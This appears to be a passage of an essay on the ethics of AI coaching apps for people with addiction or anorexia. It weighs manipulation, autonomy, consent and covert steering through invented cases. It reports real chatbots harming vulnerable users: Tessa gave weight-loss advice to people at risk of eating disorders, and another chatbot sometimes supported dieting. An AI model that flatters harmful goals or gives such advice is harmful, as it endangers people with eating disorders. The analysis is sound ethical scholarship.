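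Preferences also shift fairly predictably. A woman may sincerely decide at noon not to drink that night, want a drink when she walks past the pub at seven, and regret it by midnight. Software can therefore influence her answer to a question by choosing when to ask it. If an AI coach invites her to review her goal at seven, she may relax it, and the change will be recorded as her free choice. Gamblers set blocks in advance because their preferences shift in the same way.

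People with an addiction can have sensible reasons to be ambivalent about quitting. Someone may want to stop drinking for their children's sake but also want to keep drinking because nothing else reliably calms them down. A coach that mentions only the harm leaves out the relief they would be giving up.

Scholars disagree about how much control people with addictions have. Heyman (2017) argues that addicted people's drug use responds to its consequences. He rejects the argument that people who know the costs and want to stop, but relapse anyway, must be unable to stop. He traces that reasoning back more than four hundred years, to British clergy who called alcoholism a disease that robbed people of reason. Savulescu and Foddy, in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, challenge the idea that addiction compromises self-control. By contrast, *Craving and Control* (2023) argues that some addicted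 people lack full responsibility because their cravings aren't integrated into who they are and they can't control their conduct well enough.

A critic of manipulative coaching doesn't have to settle this dispute. Even if a gambler can resist every free bet he receives, resisting is harder when the offer arrives during a craving.

### Willing and unwilling addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses addiction to explain what makes a desire a person's own. He distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have certain desires. A second-order volition is one kind of second-order desire, in which the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

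Frankfurt describes three people addicted to a drug. The unwilling addict craves it but wants not to act on the craving. When he does act on it, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The "wanton" also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to get the desire back if it faded. He would want the drug whatever he thought about it, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free. But because he acts on the desire he wants to act on, Frankfurt says he takes the drug of his own free will.

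Frankfurt's theory easily explains what is wrong with a coach that times an offer to an unwilling addict's craving, because the coach exploits a desire the addict rejects. Anorexia is a much harder case for the theory. A woman who is starving herself is hungry and has a first-order desire to eat, but she wants not to act on it. By Frankfurt's test, skipping lunch is her own act, and eating it would mean giving in to a desire she rejects. Yet she may be freer if she acts on the desire she wishes she didn't have, which is the kind of case that readers of Pomona College's course notes on the paper are asked to look for.

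### What patients with anorexia told interviewers

Few real patients are as settled in their desires as Frankfurt's willing addict. The best-known evidence comes from the ethicists and psychiatrists Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart, who interviewed young women with anorexia in England about their illness and decisions.

In their first study, ten patients also took the MacCAT-T, a standard test of competence to decide about treatment. It checks whether patients understand the information, apply it to themselves, reason about it and express a choice. *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the study, explains that the test missed difficulties with thinking and changes in values that the interviews had revealed. This was surprising, because in studies of dementia, depression and schizophrenia the test had found problems in more patients than other methods did. The sample was small, but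 the result gives some reason to doubt that an AI coach could establish competence by quizzing a user about the risks of dieting.

Tan and colleagues later interviewed 29 patients aged 15 to 26 from four treatment centres. Many thought that anorexia makes people less able to decide about treatment. They said the illness becomes part of a person's identity, involves a struggle over control, changes what the person values, and makes the risks hard to think about. *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (Hope, Tan and colleagues, 2013) adds that anxiety can dominate a patient's beliefs, so that the real grounds for her decision differ from the reasons she gives. An AI coach may therefore answer those reasons carefully without addressing the anxiety.

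The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011) reports that almost all the women brought up a "real self" without being asked about it. Many saw anorexia as separate from that self, and some described a power struggle between the two. The researchers thought that seeing the illness as separate might help people overcome it. They also warned that making this distinction isn't the same as lacking capacity and doesn't by itself justify overriding a refusal of treatment, although an inner conflict that persists over time might suggest a lack of capacity.

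Some patients can't identify a real self for a coach to appeal to. In *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, four participants had trouble saying what they valued at all and found this distressing. A coach that asks such a person what she truly wants may press her to invent an answer.

Only two of the 29 women had ever been under a legal treatment order, but 15 described losing their freedom of choice over treatment in some way, for instance because a doctor threatened an order or their parents decided for them. All 29 accepted compulsion to save a life. They cared most about how their parents and clinicians treated them. Those who resented the restrictions generally felt belittled, punished or ignored, while others saw strict supervision as care when it came from people they trusted.

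Of the 29 women, 26 were in treatment at the time, so the findings probably underrepresent people who are content with their illness and avoid clinics. The women also described trust in people who knew them, but users can come to trust software on a much weaker basis. Winecoff and Klyman cite a ten-day field study in which users of a chatbot for managing eating disorders reported high trust in it, even though it sometimes supported dieting.

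### Whose goal is it?

Leila is 24 and has anorexia. She asks an AI coach to help her lose more weight, and says she is proudest of her self-discipline. Whether the goal is her own depends on what autonomy requires, and the main accounts of autonomy differ on that.

According to endorsement accounts, which develop Frankfurt's idea, people govern themselves when their motives fit their own point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that in the strict version, it doesn't matter where that point of view came from or whether it is rational. On that version, Leila's goal is her own if she endorses it wholeheartedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports a standard objection, that people's judgements about their desires can be as distorted as the desires themselves. Some philosophers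 therefore add that an endorsement doesn't count if the wrong sort of process produced it. Fear and starvation seem like the wrong sort. But every value has causes, so anyone who adds this condition has to say which causes disqualify an endorsement.

Other accounts require that a person be able to respond to reasons. Suppose a doctor tells Leila that her heart is in danger. If neither this warning nor anything else could lead her to change her target, she isn't governing herself on this subject, however well she argues. But it is hard to decide what counts as a good reason. *The ability to value* objects to finding patients incompetent because of what they value, since it isn't for clinicians to decide which values are correct. A more modest version requires only that Leila be able to revise her desires in light of her other beliefs and aims. Suppose she also wants to finish her degree and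 can't concentrate when she hasn't eaten. If she can see the conflict but can't let it affect her plan, that is a problem by her own standards.

Relational accounts, which Lee (2023) credits largely to feminist philosophy, focus on the people around Leila. On one version, she needs enough self-respect and self-trust to form a view of her own, and other people can prevent her from developing either. A goal she formed among people who admired her only when she was thin is therefore suspect. The account also applies to the coach, which becomes another source of approval that depends on her weight.

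Of these accounts, only endorsement gives the coach a reason to adopt Leila's target unchanged, and only if she isn't divided about it. The interviews suggest that many patients are more divided than they would seem in a single conversation. Lacking autonomy about weight also doesn't mean lacking it about everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous in general even if some can't control their smoking. Leila may be unable to govern herself about food this month and still be the right person to choose her therapist, manage her money and decide whom to tell.

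### The argument from exploited weakness

Reduced autonomy makes it more likely that a message will harm someone, but doesn't yet make the message manipulative. For that, critics of coaching apps need a further argument, which could go like this:

1. Senders manipulate people if they influence them through a weakness in their judgement, instead of through reasons they can weigh, and know or should know that they are doing so.
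2. Some techniques that inform or gently encourage most users work on certain users through such a weakness.
3. The sender knows, or should foresee, that a particular user is one of them.
4. The sender uses the technique on that user anyway.
5. So the sender manipulates that user, even if the same message to other people is innocent.

The case of the two colleagues competing for a promotion shows the appeal of this argument. Offering a colleague a drink is normally friendly, but the man who offered it knew about his rival's alcoholism.

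The first premise doesn't cover every use of a person's weakness. A coach that knows a gambler struggles on Friday evenings might offer to put him in touch with his sister then. The offer uses knowledge of his weakness but works by giving him an option to consider, so it falls outside the premise. Meal plans are harder to classify. Eating disorder clinics often use them, and a patient who lives by rules may follow one partly because it is a rule. A defender can say that she knows about the plan, can discuss it with her clinician and is regaining her ability to choose. Someone else could call it a mild and justified form of manipulation.

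The second premise is a claim about psychology, and the evidence for it is uneven. The premise is very plausible when a chatbot praises someone with anorexia for losing weight, but much less clear in cases such as step reminders sent to someone who used to binge. Winecoff and Klyman collected expert judgements rather than measuring how often chatbots cause these harms, and their experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful.

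Most of the disagreement will be about the third premise, because coaches often don't know whom they are talking to.

### Users who never disclose

Suppose Leila told the coach about her diagnosis in March, and it stored the fact. Now it tells her, "You stayed within your target every day this week. Well done!" The company built the coach's memory to tailor its replies. It can't reasonably use what Leila said to suggest a walk she'd enjoy and then claim not to know about her illness, even if no employee ever read that conversation.

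In another version, Leila has never mentioned a diagnosis, but she keeps lowering her target, asks permission to eat ordinary foods and describes intense guilt after meals. A trained person would be worried. The company should have foreseen the problem, so the case meets the premise as written. Whether this is manipulation or only negligence depends on the definition. Under Noggle's 1996 account it would be negligence, since nobody was trying to give Leila a faulty belief or emotion. Under Klenk's account it could be manipulation if the company didn't care whether its praise gave users any insight.

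Now suppose Leila hides every sign and gives a misleading reason for asking. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) notes that people with eating disorders may do this, and that chatbots, unlike clinics, don't explicitly assess a user's history or vulnerability. The company has no reason to suspect Leila in particular, but it can predict that some of its users will be like her. If 1% of a million users had an eating disorder, 10,000 people would be getting the same praise.

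A company manipulates vulnerable users if it picks a technique because of how they respond, but merely knowing that such users exist is not enough. Someone who runs a pub knows that some customers are alcoholics, but doesn't manipulate them by serving drinks at the usual price. Similarly, a company that ignores its 10,000 vulnerable users has usually been negligent, and should have chosen a safer default. But suppose a betting company's software finds a few thousand customers who nearly always return after a message at one in the morning, and sends them more. Even though no record contains the word "addiction", the company has found the weakness and is using it, so not knowing their diagnoses is no defence.

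Guessing from appearance wouldn't solve the problem either, because people often wrongly assume that anyone with a restrictive eating disorder is thin. The educator Sharon Maxwell told Winecoff and Klyman that she went undiagnosed and untreated for 19 years because people like her are encouraged to lose weight, and that she almost died.

### The cost of presuming incompetence

It would be a bad mistake for a company to refuse every user who mentions an eating disorder or addiction, even out of caution. *Shared decision making in mental health* argues that a rigid label of vulnerability leads to stigma, overprotection and the assumption that people with mental illness can't make decisions. In research, the label can exclude the people it was supposed to protect, so less is known about how to help them. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* examines one such exclusion, that of psychiatric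 inpatients from genetic research, using Luna's layers instead of a checklist.

Someone with bulimia may want help with sleep, smoking or a meal that her dietitian recommended. If a coach turns her away whenever she mentions her illness, she will learn to keep quiet about it, and the company will know even less about who needs care. Winecoff and Klyman cite research on a similar mistake by social media companies. When overzealous moderation removed people's posts about their eating disorders, they felt less autonomy and less sense of community, which can make recovery harder.

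Assessments of capacity also risk circular reasoning. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the criticism that some assessors presume incapacity because a patient has anorexia. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) quotes an observer at an English court hearing about a patient called Pam. The observer asked whether anyone with anorexia could have capacity to decide about their treatment if a woman who put her case so eloquently did not. The article answers that the illness profoundly affects thinking about food and weight but leaves other thinking relatively intact. This reasoning protects Pam's other decisions, but it does little to protect patients who can also think clearly about food from being presumed incapable. *‘Terminal anorexia’*, written by someone who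 has the illness, maintains that a person can be conflicted and still have capacity, which is a reason for caution about treating even a lasting conflict as evidence of incapacity.

The argument from exploited weakness applies even when the user is competent. It limits what the sender may do without restricting the user's right to decide. A coach could stop praising Leila for losing weight, tell her why, and keep helping her with her degree and her sleep. Similarly, a friend can stop pressing drinks on someone in recovery without judging him unable to run his own life.

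A woman who recovered from anorexia ten years ago and now has a medical reason to lose weight may find the coach's caution insulting. But if the company takes users at their word that they have recovered, it will sometimes believe someone who is still ill.

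## Whether consent or a good outcome makes pressure acceptable

A company that pressures its users can defend itself by saying that they asked for it or that it does them good. People accept both excuses in ordinary life. Personal trainers shout at paying clients, and few of us would blame a man who uses guilt to keep his brother out of a casino. Guilt trips and invented deadlines need an excuse, but some pressure, such as a blunt reminder, hardly needs one because it isn't manipulative.

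### The consent defence

The first excuse can be put as an argument:

1. Users who choose an AI coach and set a goal consent to pressure towards that goal.
2. Pressure doesn't wrong people who have consented to it.
3. So a coach that pressures users towards their goals doesn't wrong them.

The second premise relies on the normal effect of consent, which, according to Manson's *The Scope of Consent*, is to remove a reason someone else had for not acting, as when a patient allows a surgeon to operate. It is less obvious that people can consent to manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are often benign and even valuable, for example in courtship, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all of it. If she is right, a sensible adult could accept some manipulation or deception from a coach.

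The first premise is weaker. Manson describes consent as "open-but-bounded". Someone who borrows a car with permission doesn't have to call the owner at every junction, but a patient who agrees to surgery on her ear hasn't agreed to surgery on her leg. Similarly, a user who turns on reminders doesn't have to approve each one, but she hasn't agreed to be told that she is letting her daughter down.

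How far a user's permission extends depends partly on what she meant to allow and partly on what everyone takes for granted. Users of a weight-loss coach expect encouragement and perhaps some nagging, but they probably don't expect software to infer when they are lonely. Manson says people should point out any departure from shared expectations, which would require a company to mention an unusual technique before using it. The Rathenau Instituut's *Sincere support* argues that providers should have to disclose all their techniques of persuasion. Ethicists who write about nudges in health care have paid less attention to disclosure. Of the 23 studies reviewed in *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges*, by Shang, Xiong and colleagues, 22 discussed autonomy but only four discussed informed consent and transparency.

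Consent can also expire. Manson imagines a man who gets permission for a kiss, disappears, and claims twenty years later that the permission still holds. A user who agreed to tough messages in January may be grieving in June and no longer want them. Her continued subscription proves little about what she wants if the coach answers every attempt to cancel with a guilt trip. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can make consent invalid, so a company can't use consent it maintained through manipulation to justify manipulating her.

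Some people don't choose their coach freely. Kamphorst warns in *E-coaching systems and social justice* that social pressure to adopt these systems may restrict some people's liberty more than others'. An employee who would pay more for health insurance without the app may click "agree" and resent every message.

The hardest case is a goal that comes from an illness. Leila, the 24-year-old with anorexia, may be competent to accept reminders about her coursework, but her consent to pressure about her weight is doubtful. A defender can reply that every goal has causes, and that Martin's came from his father's illness.

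That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses Leila's consent out of hand, but the coach doesn't have to decide whether her consent is valid. Valid consent makes pressure permissible but doesn't oblige anyone to apply it, so the coach can turn her down either way, as a decent personal trainer would.

The defence therefore works best when users know about the technique, can easily stop it, and are pursuing a goal that isn't itself a symptom of illness. It covers the trainer who shouts, but much less of what an app might do to keep its customers.

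### The benefit defence

The second excuse doesn't need consent:

1. Some users are heading for grave harm, such as death from anorexia or the loss of a home to gambling debts.
2. Manipulation would sometimes prevent that harm when honest coaching wouldn't.
3. Manipulating people is justified when it is the only way to spare them a much greater harm.
4. So it is sometimes justified for an AI coach to manipulate its users.

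A message can be manipulative even if it helps. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Process harm is the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning, while outcome harm is the damage from what the person then believes or does. A fake health scare that gets someone to quit smoking can do the first without the second. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself because manipulated people aren't in control of their own behaviour.

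Someone who concedes that a message is manipulative can still defend it by arguing either that the benefit outweighs the wrong or that the circumstances make it not wrong at all. The second defense probably applies to bluffing at poker. The first seems to fit a friend who manipulates a woman into staying away from her abusive partner, because an honest method would still have been better. If the benefit of a manipulative message only outweighs the wrong, the company should keep looking for an honest method and switch to it as soon as it finds one, a duty it doesn't have if there was no wrong to begin with.

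Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation wrongs people only when it infringes some other right of theirs. In her example, a negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, and owes him no apology. Parmer (2024) answers in *Manipulation in Work and Play* that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up still needs a justification. He also objects that Gibert has no general theory of the rights she relies on, and that she brings in a right not to be misled when an example calls for it. If Gibert is right, nagging a gambler who asked for help might not wrong him at all, while lying to him about his losses probably would.

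Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation still wrongs someone when it serves a good aim, even if that aim is their own. He says that someone who manipulates you towards your goal isn't treating you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. This objection is strongest when people are having second thoughts.

Someone also has to decide whether the benefit is real. To support the second premise, a company would have to show that its manipulative message works and that an honest one wouldn't, and it has little incentive to look for the honest one. The company also chooses what to measure, and if it measures only weight loss, it may list a customer with an eating disorder among its best results. The customer isn't an ideal judge either if illness affects how she sees her body. A clinician would usually be a better judge than either, but probably never sees the messages.

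Defenders can fairly say that doctors and parents also act on uncertain judgements, and that someone may die if nobody acts. But the man who guilt-trips his brother outside the casino knows him well, does it once, and has to face him the next day. A company that adopts the same guilt trip as a policy uses it on thousands of people, including some it has misjudged, and may never hear what happened to them. The third premise can therefore be true in the brother's case and still give little support to the company's policy.

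### When an earlier choice overrides a later one

Psychiatry's self-binding directives draw on both defences. In these directives, people who are well ask to be treated during a future crisis, even if they refuse treatment then. Some call them Ulysses contracts, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them.

Ruhr University Bochum (2023) gives the example of bipolar disorder. During a manic episode a person may spend a lot of money and regret it later, but the law usually allows compulsory admission only when there is a risk of significant harm to health, and by then the money may be gone. In a directive, the person can describe behaviour that a partner or friend would notice, ask for admission when it appears, and list which treatments to give and which to avoid.

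*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 academic articles on these directives. The most common argument for them, found in 38 articles, was that they promote autonomy, and the most common argument against them, found in 26, was that they reduce it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the two sides may mean different things by "autonomy". Enforcing a directive serves a person's long-term plans and values but takes away their freedom to do what they want at that moment.

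Whether the person can still make the decision matters a great deal. A capacity-sensitive directive overrides a refusal only when the person has lost the mental capacity to decide about treatment. A capacity-insensitive one also overrides a competent refusal, and then it is hard to say why the person's earlier decision should outweigh their current one. Stephenson and colleagues recommend testing the capacity-sensitive kind, with capacity assessed both when the person writes the directive and when clinicians apply it. They also want people to know the risks beforehand, have help with the drafting, and have each use reviewed by someone independent.

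In a UK survey of people with bipolar disorder, 463 of 565 respondents (82%) endorsed self-binding directives, and 411 of those 463 said the reason was that their thinking is distorted when they are unwell. Only 38 respondents believed they kept their capacity when unwell, and 26 of them did not endorse directives. Support therefore seems to depend on whether people think they lose their judgement when unwell. There is less evidence on how well directives work. Only seven of the 50 articles offered any empirical evidence for their conclusions. The Netherlands has a law on directives, but legal authorisation there could take so long that the directive was useless in the crisis.

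An AI coach that holds users to an earlier decision has a similar rationale, but usually nobody has assessed the user's capacity and nobody reviews what the coach does. A craving is also usually shorter than an episode of mania, which can last for weeks and badly distort a person's thinking. Most people with a craving can still understand and weigh a decision.

### A drinker wants to drop his limit

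Last Sunday Sam set a limit on his drinking and told his coach to hold him to it. On Friday night he reaches the limit in a bar and types, "Forget it, just for tonight."

If the coach agrees to Sam's request, it fails him, because he set the limit for evenings like this one. A sycophantic chatbot is likely to make this mistake. But the coach also fails him if it refuses and sends messages about his children until he goes home. Nothing suggests that Sam has lost the capacity to decide, so this pressure would resemble a capacity-insensitive directive without the safeguards. He also never agreed to let the coach use guilt.

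Sunday's decision could also have been wrong. If Sam is physically dependent on alcohol, cutting down too quickly can be dangerous, and his request may mean that he needs a doctor. One worry about psychiatric directives is that a patient may have no way to communicate a real change of mind. A coach that treats every such request as weakness creates the same problem.

Sam and the coach could have avoided much of this by agreeing on Sunday what "hold me to it" meant. They could have decided, for example, that a new limit would take effect the next morning, and that until then the coach would remind him of his reasons once and leave him alone. On Friday, the coach could then follow that agreement and tell Sam it was doing so. Sam could still order another drink, so the arrangement is much milder than compulsory treatment or even a gambler's block on betting sites, and it needs less justification.

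Without such an agreement, the coach can ask what has changed since Sunday and then do as he says. He may drink more than he wanted to and regret it.

### A smoker asks for a harsh coach

Omar wants to give up smoking and asks his coach to be brutal. The consent defence applies well to him because he knows what the technique is and specifically asked for it. If he treats the insults as a performance, like a boxing trainer's shouting, they may not be manipulative, because nobody is trying to convince him that he is worthless. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, and Omar set the terms himself.

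The terms of consent may still be complicated. Chadha's *Conditional Consent* distinguishes two kinds of condition. One limits what the consent covers, so Omar could allow insults about his smoking but not about his marriage. The other determines whether he consents at all. If Omar agrees to insults only on condition that he isn't depressed, he hasn't agreed to any of them on a day when he is. The coach can easily follow the first kind of condition, but to follow the second it has to know his mood, which he may not mention. A human trainer might see it in his face.

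Omar's consent to brutal coaching doesn't cover inventing a lung disease. He may also be wrong about what helps him. If he stops recording cigarettes after each round of insults, the coach should point this out and suggest a different tone, even though he hasn't asked for one.

### A stricter plan during recovery from anorexia

Hannah has been recovering from anorexia for two years. She tells the coach this and asks for a stricter eating plan.

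"Stricter" could mean opposite things. If her dietitian gave her a plan with regular meals and she has been skipping some, following it more strictly means eating more. If she has just been diagnosed with coeliac disease, she has to avoid gluten, preferably with help from someone who knows her history. But if she wants fewer foods and firmer rules because she feels guilty after eating, the request may be a sign of relapse.

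A coach that writes a more restrictive plan in that last case has done what Hannah asked without tricking her, but it may also have helped bring back an illness that can kill her. Her request would not make that harm any less serious.

Refusing to write the plan doesn't override her, because she can still eat as she likes. The coach can tell her plainly that it won't help her restrict her food, explain why, and offer to help her talk to her dietitian, all without frightening or deceiving her.

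If the coach refuses, Hannah might take the request to another chatbot and leave out her history, which is a reason to refuse kindly and keep helping her with other things. If the coach has misjudged her and she is well, she loses some time and is rightly annoyed, but that is much less harmful than a relapse.

### Covert steering towards eating

Leila now uses her coach to plan her studies. The company knows that she has anorexia, and it wants her to eat. Without ever telling her why, the coach books her breaks at mealtimes, suggests spending them with a friend who always wants lunch, and, whenever she worries about an exam, mentions that food helps concentration.

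Everything it says is true. On Noggle's 1996 account this isn't manipulation, because the company is moving her towards what it sincerely thinks she has most reason to do. On the hidden-influence account it probably is, because the company conceals its purpose and uses her exam worries. A defender who says it isn't manipulative has to defend a definition of manipulation, while one who says it is manipulative but justified has to show that the danger is grave, that the steering is likely to work, and that no honest approach would.

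Although the danger is grave, the coach could be open about what it is doing and say, "I've put your breaks at mealtimes because I think eating would help you. Do you want to keep them there?" Leila might say no, whereas covert scheduling might have got her to eat for a few weeks. But if she found out about it, she might stop trusting the coach about anything, including her degree. The patients Tan and colleagues interviewed accepted compulsion to save a life, and trust affected how they experienced it. Unlike patients under compulsory treatment, who know about it and can challenge it, Leila can't challenge steering she hasn't noticed.

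Research ethics offers a compromise. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, proposes "second order consent", in which researchers tell people before they enrol that a study uses deception. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* suggests telling participants which subject they may be deceived about and promising to be honest about everything else. On a day when she wants to recover, Leila could agree that the coach may steer her towards meals without pointing it out each time. This would be a small self-binding directive that she could cancel.

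*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* cites limited research suggesting that the warning needn't ruin the effect. *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process* supports this for pain relief, but pain relief is very different from eating with anorexia. Pugh (2015) goes further and argues that at least one kind of deception is compatible with respecting a patient's autonomy.

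Lying to Leila about what is in her lunch would be much harder to defend than timing her breaks. It would give her a false belief about the thing she fears most, and if she discovered the lie, she might become afraid of food that other people prepare. The coach also should not use covert steering to deal with an emergency. If she says she has fainted, it should tell her to get medical help and help her reach someone.

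### Complacency about good advice

*Why option generation matters for the design of autonomous e-coaching systems* (Kamphorst and Kalis, 2014) raises a problem that remains even when a coach has consent and gives good advice. In its example, Alice wants to lose weight, and her coach suggests taking the stairs as she arrives at work. She may have been thinking only of the lift. The message doesn't force her to do anything, but it changes which options she considers. If this happens many times a day, it soon becomes difficult to tell which ideas were hers.

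On endorsement accounts of autonomy, it doesn't matter where a suggestion came from as long as the person who follows it agrees with it. On a rival view, people are autonomous when they act on their own lasting inclinations, so the source of the idea does matter. Kamphorst and Kalis don't take sides, but they ask whether interference from an AI coach could harm autonomy "despite explicit consent".

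Kamphorst's doctoral thesis, *Autonomy-Respectful E-Coaching Systems* (2020), warns that users of coaching systems may become complacent. These systems make suggestions that users haven't seen before, using techniques that may change over time and from one situation to another. Users therefore have to keep comparing the suggestions with their own goals, plans and values, which takes effort, and they may stop doing it. Kamphorst argues that this complacency erodes a person's "practical standpoint", roughly the set of commitments from which they decide what to do, and so leaves them with less say in the course of their own life.

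Martin might follow his AI coach's dinner suggestions for a year and eat well. One day it suggests skipping the weekly meal with his brother, because restaurant food keeps putting him over his target, and he agrees without thinking. If he had thought about it, he would have realised he cares more about his brother than about the target. By Kamphorst's argument, something had already gone wrong during the year of good dinners, because Martin had stopped asking whether the suggestions suited him.

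This last step is open to doubt. People often follow recipes and doctors' advice without comparing them with their values, and someone who doesn't want to think about dinner may have good reasons for leaving it to software. Frankfurt would presumably say that Martin's habit is his own if he is content with it. The argument is more convincing when a coach advises on many parts of a person's life, or on central ones. It is also a claim about a risk, not an estimate of how many users become complacent or how quickly.

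If Kamphorst is right, complacency weakens the consent defence, because users who no longer examine a coach's suggestions won't notice when they have a reason to withdraw consent. This may especially affect someone like Hannah, who spent years obeying rules about food. A coach that tells her what to eat at every meal could keep her healthy while she puts off learning to decide for herself. A dietitian would normally hand those decisions back as she recovered, but a company that charges by the month has a financial reason not to.

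## How coaching on food and weight can harm people at risk

Leila and Hannah are invented, but Tessa, a real chatbot for people worried about eating disorders, started giving weight-loss advice. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) withdrew it in 2023. It is the best-documented failure of its kind, partly because researchers had tested an earlier version that seemed to help.

### From a tested script to untested replies

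Psychologists built the chatbot Tessa to deliver a prevention course to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but didn't have one. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) explains that an older internet version of the course worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants, but that moderators cost too much to provide for large numbers of people. Tessa was supposed to supply some of that encouragement automatically. It led users through eight conversations on subjects such as advertising, exercise and comparing oneself with others, using replies the researchers had written in advance.

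The clinical psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her team ran a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), comparing a chatbot with a waiting list in 700 women at high risk. Worries about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group at both three and six months, but the difference was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Overall symptoms also fell more at three months, but not at six. The chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal. Most encouragingly, the odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder for six months were about twice as high with the chatbot (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). A waiting list is a weak comparison, though, because people on it get no attention.

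Even the scripted Tessa sometimes said harmful things. Chan and colleagues reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and found that its generic praise could reinforce harmful comments. When Tessa asked users to describe a time when they had felt best about their bodies, one recalled being underweight. The scripted reply congratulated her on recognising a moment of confidence and said Tessa would help her feel that way more often. The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. They also used software that classified comments as positive, negative or unclear so that Tessa could pick a matching prewritten reply. The team spent no more than 60 hours over six months reading the transcripts, and found only a few minor errors among the last 26,305 comments.

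Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, cite one of Tessa's inappropriate replies as evidence that this software means it was never truly scripted. But that reply was a script, and the software was part of the repair. Their stronger argument is that nobody can assume a chatbot will perform as it did in a trial once its software has changed.

In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a generative AI feature to the chatbot that composed new answers to users' questions, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

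By May 2023 NEDA was closing its helpline, staffed by people for more than 20 years, and promoting the chatbot Tessa as a resource for prevention. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that the helpline's workers had recently voted to unionise. Sharon Maxwell, the educator who went undiagnosed for 19 years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answer mentioned healthy eating habits, and when she asked for details, it told her how fast she could lose weight and how much less to eat. She said this sounded like what she had heard on a commercial diet programme at age ten. NEDA took Tessa down within 24 hours of receiving her screenshots.

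### Was it manipulation?

Tessa's advice was certainly wrong for its audience, although Maxwell herself said that it might sound benign to most people.

It is much harder to show that Tessa manipulated anyone. Noggle's 1996 account requires someone to be trying to give users a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and neither Cass nor NEDA had any reason to want these users to diet. The hidden-influence account doesn't fit either, because Tessa gave its advice openly and nobody had aimed the advice at a weakness. Klenk's definition comes closest because it concerns carelessness, but it still requires a manipulator who wants to get people to do, think or feel something. Cass seems to have been careless about what Tessa told people, without using it to influence them in any particular way.

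Negligence is a better description, and there had been warnings. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, showed NEDA that Tessa was urging her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. The wording was quickly removed. Rauws said it came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that in early 2023 the generative feature broke NEDA's guidelines and NEDA reported it. Thompson said she didn't know what he was referring to.

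If Rauws is right, both organisations knew the new feature could go wrong and kept it running, but if Thompson is right, a company rewrote a health product without telling the charity whose name was on it. Winecoff and Klyman repeat NEDA's version, but the dispute affects only how to divide the blame. The original team had shown that reading transcripts took few resources, and one bad answer could do Tessa's users a lot of harm.

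The transcripts that caused the alarm came from Maxwell and Ostroff, who both work in the field. The transcripts show what Tessa could tell a patient, but not that a patient followed the advice and became ill.

### Tracking food and exercise

Tessa's bad answers were a fault, and switching the chatbot off could stop them. Many coaches also ask people to record their food, weight or exercise every day, and this self-monitoring might do harm even if every message the coach sends is sensible.

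Surveys give some reason to worry about fitness and diet trackers. *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* (Moody, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies with 10,584 participants. Of the eight one-off surveys that used a general measure of disordered eating, seven found more of it among people who used trackers. In one survey of 1,357 people, those who had ever used a calorie-tracking app scored almost one standard deviation higher for disordered eating than those who hadn't, a large difference. In another study, 83% of 78 eating disorder clinic patients who used MyFitnessPal, a popular food diary app, said it had contributed to their illness at least somewhat, and 30% said "very much".

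In interviews for *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours* (Eikey, 2021), 24 participants used diet apps while describing their thoughts aloud. They said the apps triggered or worsened their eating disorder symptoms by focusing on numbers, encouraging overuse and giving certain kinds of feedback. Some apps warn users who record very little food, to discourage them from restricting. According to Moody and colleagues, Eikey's research also found that such a warning can motivate people to keep restricting.

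None of this establishes that tracking causes eating disorders. If people who count calories in an app have more symptoms than people who don't, the app may be the cause. But someone who already has anorexia may download the app to restrict their food, and someone who badly wants to be thinner may, for that reason, both download it and start skipping meals. A survey would find the same difference in each case. More than one explanation can also be true, as when people with symptoms seek out an app that then makes them worse.

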